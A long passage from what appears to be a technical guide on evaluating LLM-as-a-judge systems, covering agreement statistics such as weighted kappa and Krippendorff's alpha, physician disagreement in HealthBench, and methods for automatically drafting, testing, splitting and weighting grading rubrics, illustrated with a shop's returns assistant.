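Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for ordered levels. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the first rater put at level i and the second at level j, and eᵢⱼ is the share to expect by chance. The cost wᵢⱼ is usually either the distance between the levels or its square.

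The shop grades directions for starting a return at three levels: none, the website, or the order page. Suppose the staff and the judge each place 20, 30 and 50 of 100 answers at these levels, respectively, and agree on 80 answers. Ordinary kappa is then 0.68, regardless of how they disagree on the other 20. Weighted kappa also depends on the size of each disagreement, here penalized by the square of the number of levels between the two grades. It is 0.84 if all 20 disagreements are one level apart, but 0.34 if all 20 are between "none" and "order page".

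Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits a project where different staff label different answers:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same answer, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For a panel of five judge models, Han and Kim used a distance that accounts for the order of the points on three- or five-point scales, and a same-or-different rule for yes-or-no verdicts.

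On complete yes-or-no data, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, an extension of kappa to several raters. Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation as α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F)/(NR), where N is the number of answers and R is the number of raters. For 100 answers, three raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001, so reporting both adds nothing. Alpha also has the same weakness as kappa on lopsided data, and is 0.12 in the shop's first example.

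Numerical scores need a measure of absolute error as well. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports correlation, average error and kappa on pass/fail decisions, because each can miss some disagreements. A judge that marks every exam two points lower than the human graders do still has a correlation of 1 with them. The average error shows that the judge is too strict, and kappa can show whether it fails candidates whom the human graders would pass.

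### Confidence intervals

With only 100 answers, these figures are imprecise. In the shop's first example, standard large-sample formulas give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.91 for raw agreement, 0.70 to 0.91 for AC1 and −0.14 to 0.36 for kappa. Because that last interval includes zero, the shop cannot rule out that its judge does no better than chance. With balanced classes, the interval for kappa is 0.54 to 0.82.

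To estimate kappa to within about 0.1, the shop would need roughly 630 answers with the lopsided mix but only about 210 with the balanced one. It can reduce the labelling needed by collecting more answers that are likely to be wrong. But it must then state the new mix, because these agreement figures will not apply to ordinary traffic.

For small sets, Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap to such formulas. The shop would draw a new sample of the same size from its labelled answers, allowing repeats, and recompute kappa. It would repeat this thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each draw should take a whole answer with all its criteria, or a whole conversation if several answers come from one. Treating every verdict as independent usually makes the interval too narrow, because one misreading by the judge can make several verdicts wrong.

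A judge's errors also distort the pass rates it reports later. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects for this, using intervals that include the uncertainty from both the new answers and the human-labelled ones. A standard correction of this kind is:

true pass rate ≈ (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real passes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. Both are 0.84 for the judge in the balanced example, so if it passes 70% of new answers, the corrected rate is 0.54/0.68, or about 79%. For the first judge, with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.2, the denominator is only 0.11. The correction therefore turns a one-point error in its pass rate into a nine-point error, which makes the corrected rate unreliable for a judge this weak.

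### HealthBench and the limits of human agreement

If experts disagree about an answer, no single verdict can match them all. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, has the best data on this problem. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply across many, and HealthBench tests judge models on these. Under one of them, an answer passes only if it does not ask the user for more information.

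To check the judges, physicians marked whether answers met these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 labels from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases that each consist of one prompt, one answer and one criterion. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709, and the physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the medical theme.

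Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. About 94% of cases had exactly two raters, so in most of these disagreements any verdict would match one physician and contradict the other. If every case had two raters, a judge that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would still match only 77.5% + 22.5%/2, or about 89%, of the individual labels. The physicians' raw agreement was 77.5%, but 77% of labels were "met", so correcting for chance gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

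The disagreement does not come mainly from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to particular cases or random. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty did not help explain the disagreement either, since no two of 26 specialties differed significantly.

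Disagreement was more common when prompts lacked information. HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged some prompts as lacking context or being ambiguously phrased, and the disagreement rate on these was 28.0%. It was 13.4% when the only uncertainty was an open medical question, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation, so better prompts would remove only part of the disagreement. The shop should still make sure that its raters have the delivery date, because without it they can only guess whether "you have nine days left" is correct.

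Nobody knows how much of the rest is random, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reexamined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The shop can measure how consistent its own raters are by having each one relabel only a few dozen answers some weeks later.

A fixed target such as "kappa above 0.8" makes little sense across tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead compares judges with human raters on the same material. The raters' average kappa was 0.801, and a judge counted as human-like if its average was within one standard deviation of theirs. The judges that passed had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, by contrast, two physicians would fall far short of 0.8.

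Matching the human level does not prove that a judge is as good as a person. People may disagree on borderline cases while the judge makes a few obvious mistakes, and both can produce the same kappa. When Han and Kim checked their judges on invented examples, two judge models passed an answer that consisted only of follow-up questions, under the HealthBench criterion that forbids them. One correctly explained that the answer failed, then returned "met". Reading some of the disagreements is the only way to find errors like this.

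### Agreement in other expert settings

Results from other fields vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judge models and medical experts across ten studies. Lopsided labels can inflate raw agreement, as in one study it reviewed where raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59.

The RAND study measured average error on a common scale, and this error can't be converted into kappa. When Dev and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the whole rubric in a single call, its grades differed from the experts' by an average of 4% of the scale on the DNA-ordering task, 10% on harmful requests, 12% on biology answers and 13% on essays. On a scale from 1 to 6, 13% is about two-thirds of a point.

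Breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria did not help. GPT-4.1's error rose from 10% to 24% on harmful requests and stayed at about 13% on essays. The weights came from synthetic examples, so poor weights may have caused the failure, rather than the splitting itself.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, compared judges with experts on a much more open-ended task. Twenty-five machine-learning experts read research plans for 100 goals. For each goal, three of them compared a plan from a specially trained model with one from the original model. The work took 225 hours. The judges' agreement with the majority of experts on which plan was better overall was:

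| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini have almost the same raw agreement but very different kappas, though the margin of error on each kappa is about 0.2, so the difference is uncertain. A majority vote of the three judges gave worse agreement than GPT-5-Thinking alone.

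Agreement was much lower on individual rubric items, at 39% to 59%, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.25. The judges were stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' decisions to fail an item, but with only 22% to 49% of their decisions to pass one. Goel and colleagues think the two groups treated partial success differently. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, while judges using the standard grading prompt are instructed to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific or cost-efficient.

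Low agreement of this kind reflects the instructions as much as the judges, so the shop should give its staff and its judge model the same rule for partial success before comparing their labels.

### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on judge models and found that authors rarely stated how they had handled ties, invalid outputs or abstentions. Their checklist has eleven items:

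1. Name the type of verdict before the statistic: yes-or-no, pairwise, ordered levels, continuous scores, or labels that include "cannot assess".
2. For yes-or-no verdicts, report at most one of Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient. All five give the same number on such data, so listing several only looks like extra evidence.
3. Report raw agreement together with a measure that takes account of how often each rater says "met", preferably kappa.
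4. Publish the full table of verdicts, or at least precision and recall. Kappa is the same whether a judge wrongly fails 20 answers and wrongly passes 5 or the reverse, so it cannot show whether the judge is strict or lenient.
5. Say what happened to criteria on which all the human labels or all the judge's verdicts were the same. Correlations are undefined there, so list these criteria with their counts and mark them "not applicable".
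6. State how every figure treats abstentions, ties and invalid outputs. In one example with 100 verdicts, raw agreement is 0.714 without the abstentions, 0.700 if they count as "unmet" and 0.600 if "cannot assess" is a third label.
7. Report how often the judge abstains, ties or returns something invalid. A kappa of 0.7 means less if the judge abstained on 40% of the answers than if it abstained on 5%.
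8. If the figures leave out abstentions, give the share of answers that remain, and check whether the judge tends to abstain on the hard ones.
9. With three or more labels, publish the cost assigned to each kind of disagreement.
10. Say how the figures combine criteria. Suppose one criterion applies to 80% of answers and has a kappa of 0.9, and another applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. The average of the two is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85.
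11. For a panel of judges, choose one statistic for agreement within the panel and publish each judge's table of verdicts.

The checklist assumes the human labels are reliable, which Rao and Callison-Burch admit is doubtful for subjective tasks. The shop should therefore add how many people labelled each answer, whether they worked blind, how often they agreed before discussion, and how it settled disputes. Every agreement figure also needs a confidence interval. For the return period, the entry on the judge might read: "100 answers, 90 correct according to staff; raw agreement 0.84; kappa 0.11 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.36); judge caught 2 of 10 wrong answers; no abstentions."

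## Drafting criteria automatically

Once a team has human labels, it can have a model draft the criteria. The methods differ mainly in what they give the model to work from: a description of the task, labelled pairs of answers, rubrics for similar prompts, or several competing drafts. This source material limits what the rubric can contain, so a model that has not seen the shop's policy, for example, cannot write a criterion about its 30-day rule.

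### From the task or prompt alone

The simplest method is to describe the task and ask a model for criteria. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. A model reads the task description and writes several criteria, each with a name, a definition and a scale. It then writes scoring instructions for each criterion and uses them to score sample outputs. The test covered five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and four datasets that already had human criteria and scores.

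The models wrote five to seven criteria per dataset from the description alone. On average across the five models, 91% of these criteria matched a human one for open-ended dialogue, 87% for general assistant answers, 73% for summaries of biomedical articles and 61% for news summaries. These percentages do not measure how many human criteria the models missed. Also showing the models a good and a bad output had no consistent effect. The average match rose from 73% to 94% for Llama but fell from 86% to 68% for GPT-4o.

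The models had more trouble applying the criteria. When different models scored dialogue with criteria that GPT-4o or Llama had written, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.39 to 0.81. On the biomedical summaries it ranged from -0.11 to 0.18, so different models' scores on a criterion such as "accuracy" were almost unrelated. The problem remained with human-written criteria, where the models' correlation with human scores was 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue but only -0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries. The models probably lacked the biomedical knowledge to apply either set of criteria.

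A preliminary experiment at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested whether a model's own principles make it a better judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times for each benchmark item. They kept only the principles that produced scores matching the known correct preference. The table shows the accuracy of two judge models on difficult chat comparisons (Chat Hard) and on comparisons that depend on following exact instructions (IFEval).

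| Judge model | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles made almost no difference, except for Gemma on Chat Hard. The filtered principles helped in every case, but the filter used the correct answers to the benchmark items. The gain therefore indicates what good selection could add, and a team should not expect it on new prompts. Liu and colleagues later trained a model to write principles for each prompt, rewarding it when the resulting scores put the best answer first.

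Drafts written without examples tend to be generic. If a shop tells the model only that its assistant answers questions about returns, the model will probably suggest accuracy, clarity and politeness as criteria. The shop should at least add its returns policy, which contains the terms a correct answer has to state.

### From preference pairs

When people have labelled which of two answers they prefer, a model can draft a criterion that names the difference between them. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, reverses Constitutional AI by deriving principles from preferences. A model proposes principles that could explain each label. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then checks how many labels in the whole dataset each principle reproduces, and the best ones form a short list.

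That last check matters because several criteria can usually explain the preference in a single pair. The shop's staff preferred answer A, which gave the correct 30-day return period, to answer B, which was longer and invented terms. From this pair, a model could draft the correct criterion that an answer should state the right return period, or the mistaken one that it should be short.

In a second pair for the same headphones question, answer C says only "Yes, you can return them." Answer D adds the 30 days and the order page, and staff prefer it. From this pair alone, a model could easily infer that longer answers are better. The table shows whether each candidate criterion would have picked the answer staff preferred.

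| Candidate criterion | A preferred to B | D preferred to C |
|---|---|---|
| States that the customer has 30 days from delivery | Right | Right |
| Invents no term absent from the policy | Right | Tie |
| Is the shorter answer | Right | Wrong |
| Is the longer answer | Wrong | Right |

Both criteria about length fail when the shop tests them on the other pair. If the longer answer had won in every pair, testing on these labels would not have revealed the mistake. The shop's development set should therefore include pairs in which the longer answer loses and pairs in which the answers are similar in length.

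Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Rubric*, use a longer procedure that needs very few pairs:

1. **Propose.** A model reads the prompt, both answers, the label and comments from human experts, and writes a few criteria.
2. **Evaluate.** A judge model reads the same prompt and answers with the new criteria but without the label, and picks a winner.
3. **Revise.** If the judge picks the wrong answer, a model rewrites the criteria with the failed version in front of it. This can go on for ten rounds.
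4. **Select.** Software chooses a small, varied set from the criteria for all the pairs.
5. **Organise.** A model arranges the chosen criteria into five general themes, each with a few specific tips.

For the selection step, software turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the set R with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

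The columns of E are the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria in the set, I is the identity matrix, and ε controls how finely the measure distinguishes meanings. C is larger when the embeddings point in different directions. With ε² = 0.5, two criteria with embeddings of length 1 give a C of ½ ln 3 (about 0.55) if they are identical and ½ ln 4 (about 0.69) if they are unrelated. Checking every set would take too long, so the software repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises C the most.

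The procedure used 70 pairs, or 1.5% of the available data, in seven batches of ten before new batches stopped adding much. With the resulting rubric, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing judges, rose from 75.6% to 82.3%. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 74.4% to 80.9%, but showing it five labelled examples instead lowered its accuracy to 72.6%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, however, the same rubric cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 87.7% to 83.2%.

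Both revising and selecting the criteria seem to help. Qwen3-32B scored 79.8% on RewardBench 2 without revision and 79.1% with randomly selected criteria. But revision without the failed criteria as feedback still gave 82.0%, so the feedback added very little on this benchmark.

The method checks each criterion only against the pair it came from, so "longer is better" passes whenever the longer answer won. The selection step does not catch this because it favours variety without testing whether a criterion is true. Some tips in the supposedly general rubric also apply only to single prompts. Under the theme of factual accuracy, one tip concerns the plot of the video game *Undertale* and another tells the judge to credit "Steamboat Willie" as an early cartoon with synchronised sound. In the same way, the shop's rubric for all returns could include a tip about headphones.

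In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues use answer pairs on a much larger scale to train a model that can write rubrics from the prompt alone. They collected about 35,700 prompts from public datasets, with better and worse answers to each. A model reads each prompt and its ranked answers, then writes "hard rules" for explicit requirements, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and "principles" for implied qualities, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the answers with its rubric, and the team keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the original ranking. Finally, they train one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them.

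In one example, the prompt asked for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judge models preferred a more vivid answer that broke the limit, while the trained judge applied the hard rule and rejected it. The two trained 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 across the benchmarks, compared with 57.7 when the untrained model did both jobs. Better rubrics may account for only part of the gain, because the training also changed the judge.

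The labels may also be biased. For the science and medical prompts, the answers were ranked by two reward models (models trained to score answers) rather than by people. If those models scored longer answers higher, the drafted criteria could turn that bias into a rule, and the consistency check would then approve the rule because it matched the labels. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges that its rubrics may inherit biases from the underlying models and datasets.

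### From rubrics for similar prompts

A team that already has some good rubrics can use them as examples. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) retrieves the earlier prompts most similar to the new one and gives them, along with their human-written rubrics, to a model that then writes the new rubric. The experiment used Qwen3-14B, with 20 retrieved examples for each HealthBench prompt and five for each ResearchRubrics prompt.

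The researchers first tested whether prompt-specific criteria are worth writing. They gave several Qwen judge models a physician's answer and a deliberately bad answer to the same HealthBench prompt. The judges used no rubric, five broad headings such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by many prompts, or the physicians' criteria for that prompt. The prompt-specific criteria did best, and the 37 shared ones also beat having no rubric. With coarser criteria, the judges often passed both answers, which produced many ties. In the shop's case, "communicates well" would not separate answer A from answer B.

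The bad answers made this test fairly easy for prompt-specific criteria. A model had written them to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen prompts, so they probably didn't address the question properly. A more realistic mistake, such as one wrong dose in an otherwise good answer, could give a different result.

Retrieval improved the drafts. On 300 HealthBench prompts, Dhole and Agichtein scored physicians' answers with both the generated and the physicians' own rubrics and compared the results:

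| How the model drafted the rubric | Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 0.43 | -0.04 |
| With random examples | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| With similar examples | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 1 | 0.37 |

Retrieval also did better than training the model on human rubrics, which reached a correlation of 0.46. The version with similar examples did best when the model wrote the rubric without reasoning first.

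The negative average in the first row looks odd for physicians' answers. One published example suggests a cause. For a question from someone in labour at a small rural health post, the model working from the prompt alone wrote five criteria with negative weights, and all five described good behaviour. One deducted 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a judge that follows the rubric literally will penalise a safe answer. The draft written with similar examples made this mistake in only one of its five negative criteria. A program cannot easily detect the error, so someone should read every negative criterion before using it.

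Retrieved examples tend to bring drafts closer to physicians' criteria but also cause repetition. With them, drafts missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of drafted criteria had no counterpart among the physicians', also down from 56%. But the share of overlapping pairs of criteria rose from 13% to 17%. A draft might reward an answer for recommending a transfer to hospital and also penalise it for failing to recommend one, which counts the same advice twice.

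For the headphones question, the shop could retrieve its rubrics for questions about shoes and a kettle. It could reuse the criterion about starting from the order page, but it would need to change the number in a criterion about how many days remain.

### From several drafts of the same rubric

Another approach is to compare or combine several drafts for one prompt. *RubricHub* (2026), by Li, Zhao and colleagues, pools criteria from several models and refines them from coarse to fine, without human labels. One model may include a requirement that another omits. However, pooling produces more near-duplicates to remove, and it cannot supply a requirement that every model left out.

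Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, use several drafts from one model as a training signal. Their method improves a rubric writer with nothing but unlabelled prompts. The model writes eight rubrics for a prompt. For each usable rubric, a second model writes an answer that tries to satisfy it, and then scores all the answers with all the rubrics. A rubric earns a high reward if its answer does well under the other rubrics too. The main reward for rubric i is

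rᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ/Pⱼ

m is the number of usable rubrics, sᵢⱼ is the number of points that the answer written for rubric i earns under rubric j, and Pⱼ is the sum of rubric j's positive weights. The reward is therefore the average pointwise score of one answer across all the drafts. Smaller rewards favour rubrics and criteria that separate the answers, and a penalty discourages criteria that always produce the same verdicts as each other.

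Imagine three drafts for the headphones question, with equal weights. The first requires the return period and the order page, the second requires the return period and a friendly tone, and the third requires only a friendly tone. If each answer does exactly what its own rubric requires and nothing more, the scores are:

| | Under draft 1 | Under draft 2 | Under draft 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
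| Answer for draft 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Answer for draft 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Answer for draft 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The broader second draft beats the third, as intended. But the first draft, which covers the two things the customer needs to know, only ties with the draft about friendliness. Agreement between drafts indicates what the model usually writes, which may not be what the shop cares about.

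The signal still works fairly well in practice. For each of 700 prompts in medicine, finance, law and research, Chen and colleagues ranked eight models' answers twice, once with an expert rubric and once with a generated one. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.45 for their 8-billion-parameter GenRubric model, 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.26 for the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer from OpenRubrics. GenRubric's small lead over GPT-5.2 may come partly from covering more requirements, since its rubrics were about twice as long. On ProfBench tasks outside finance, which the training had not covered, the 14-billion-parameter version of GenRubric reached 0.33 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.19.

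Before GenRubric's self-consistency training on unlabelled prompts, the team fine-tuned the model on 180,000 examples from RubricHub and 27,000 more that they made in a similar way. The fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's correlation from 0.17 to 0.32, and the self-consistency training raised it to 0.45. Without the fine-tuning, the self-consistency training reached only 0.28. A small company would find it much easier to use the finished model than to repeat the process.

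### How far machine-written rubrics fall short

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of human and machine rubrics. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference label and a human-written rubric. The pairs come from existing datasets and cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction-following and safety.

The researchers kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways: the prompt had several requirements, including unstated ones; the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident; or the pair involved reasoning errors that a reader could miss by looking only at the final answer.

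Nine expert annotators worked on the rubrics, which have 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria each. They saw only the prompt, so they could not tailor the criteria to the answers. Two annotators wrote separate versions, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only what both supported. Further checks removed contradictions and overlaps.

Seven judge models then compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric:

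| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

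Guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose 19 points when it used its own rubric, but the other six judges each gained less than 7 points from theirs. All seven gained far more from the human rubric. The gap between the two kinds of rubric is about as large for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so better general ability had not closed it by early 2026, when the newest of these models came out. More recent models may do better, and a later method, Support Vector Rubrics, is designed to narrow the gap in a different way.

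A test with people suggests that human rubrics don't merely suit these AI judges better. On 100 of the pairs, two human evaluators chose the right answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written, so even careful readers often choose the wrong answer when the criteria are wrong. Gemini itself scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own.

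Using more computing power on the drafts did not help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Extra rounds of refinement changed the results by about a point or less. These tests sampled from one model at a time, so mixing models, as RubricHub does, might still help.

Zhang and colleagues compared the drafts with the human rubrics criterion by criterion to find out what the drafts lacked. Five drafting methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and the one that recovered the most starts from broad criteria that people have written. Between 54% and 76% of the machine-written criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which is too harsh. The human rubrics list only essential requirements and the matching rules were strict, so an unmatched criterion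 could still be sensible.

The published examples share a pattern. The models turned the literal request into a checklist and did not ask whether an assistant should fulfil it:

- **Impossible requests.** A user wanted code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and to define what it does cover. The machine rubric required particular software libraries and took complete coverage for granted, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything.
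- **Missing information.** Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The machine rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that simply assumed 3% won.
- **Requests to refuse.** On the safety pairs, judges with machine-written rubrics were right only 25% to 39% of the time, well below chance. The drafts rewarded answers for supplying what the user had asked for. With human rubrics, accuracy was 89% to 95%.

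Even with human rubrics, the best accuracy was about 85%, partly because judges' verdicts sometimes contradicted their own findings. In one coding example, a judge found that an answer lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required but still chose it for its better explanation.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, because the researchers selected pairs that mislead judges. It may also be smaller where requirements vary less than they do across coding, chat and safety. That could help explain why models' rubrics performed so well in the study by Shah and colleagues, which covered only clinical notes.

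The shop's questions are also fairly uniform, but customers sometimes leave out details. Someone may ask "Can I still return my headphones?" without saying when they arrived. A model could easily draft the criterion "states how many days remain", which would reward an assistant for guessing. A person who handles returns would know to write "asks for the delivery date". The shop should ask its staff for a few criteria of this kind before it generates more drafts. With two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% on RubricBench, about 17 points above its result with a full rubric of its own.

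## Filtering, splitting and weighting the drafted criteria

A drafted rubric can leave out a requirement, repeat one, include criteria that every answer passes, reward the wrong behaviour, or use wording that judges interpret differently. A careful reader can spot some of these faults, but others appear only when judge models apply the criteria to real answers. A team should therefore collect sample answers before it starts editing.

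### Testing a draft on sample answers

Suppose a model has drafted six criteria for the headphones question. The shop gets five sample answers from a strong language model and three from a weak one, and three judge models check each answer against every criterion. The table shows, for each criterion, how many answers pass by majority vote and on how many all three judges agree.

| Drafted criterion | Strong model's answers passing (of 5) | Weak model's answers passing (of 3) | Judges unanimous (of 8) |
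|---|---|---|---|
| States that the customer has 30 days from delivery | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Mentions the headphones | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Sounds friendly | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Has a warm tone | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Offers an effortless return, such as a pickup | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Handles the request appropriately | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every answer mentions the headphones, so that criterion cannot affect a ranking and the shop can drop it. But a criterion can be worth keeping even when every answer gets the same result on it. If none of the eight answers invents a term, a criterion against invented terms won't affect the ranking either, but it guards against the mistake the shop most wants to catch.

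The criterion about an effortless return favours the wrong model, since 67% of the weak model's answers pass it and only 20% of the strong model's do. This test assumes the strong model writes better answers. With human labels, the shop can check directly whether a criterion favours the answers its staff preferred.

Software can find near-duplicate criteria in a long draft, such as "sounds friendly" and "has a warm tone", by comparing their embeddings. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) looks for pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. It also tests whether each criterion serves a stated objective, and mixes in decoys, such as generic statements about quality, to see whether the model doing the checking can reject them.

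The three judges all agree on only three of the eight answers for "handles the request appropriately", and random yes-or-no verdicts would agree on two on average. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that tone and helpfulness are harder to judge reliably than length or format, yet many rubrics weight them all equally. Minor criteria may also be noisier. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges on research reports, kappa was 0.48 for "nice-to-have" criteria and 0.57 and 0.53 for the two more important groups.

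The table doesn't show gaps, because a missing criterion has no row. To find them, the shop has to list what a good answer requires and look for each item in the draft. The draft covers only one of the shop's three original requirements, the return period. Labelled pairs can reveal other gaps. If two answers get the same verdicts on every criterion but staff clearly prefer one, the draft is probably missing something.

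### Splitting broad criteria

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which researchers at Meta introduced in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, splits criteria that too many answers meet:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to the prompt, and a model drafts criteria with these answers in view.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones.
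3. One filter removes criteria that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over answers from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. Software weights the remaining criteria, allowing for correlations between them.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

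If seven of eight answers meet "explains the returns process", RRD might split it into "states that the customer has 30 days from delivery" and "tells the customer to start from the order page". But if five of the eight answers mention the order page, RRD will try to split that criterion too, even though it covers only one fact. The Meta researchers warn that excessive splitting can produce criteria that track stylistic quirks of the sample answers. They rely on the redundancy filter and the limit on rejections to contain this.

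They tested RRD on 350 JudgeBench pairs and on about 10,200 human preference pairs from a benchmark called PPE. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged with them:

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Drafted from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Drafted with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
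| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Much of GPT-4o's gain on JudgeBench depends on which model wrote the sample answers. RRD still reached 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so Gemini's samples may have revealed some of them. The PPE results are better evidence for splitting and filtering, because the sample answers alone did not help there.

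The filter that compares a strong and a weak model can also remove good criteria. People sometimes prefer a cautious or brief answer, or a refusal, to the longer and more confident answer the stronger model writes. For topics where this happens, the Meta researchers recommend switching the filter off or comparing several strong models.

### Counting one quality twice

Overlapping criteria distort a score because each adds its own weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* also describes how several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one. Both problems occur if the shop gives equal weight to the return period, "sounds friendly" and "has a warm tone". Answer A, which is correct but plain, then scores 1/3, while Answer B, which is warm but wrongly promises 60 days, scores 2/3.

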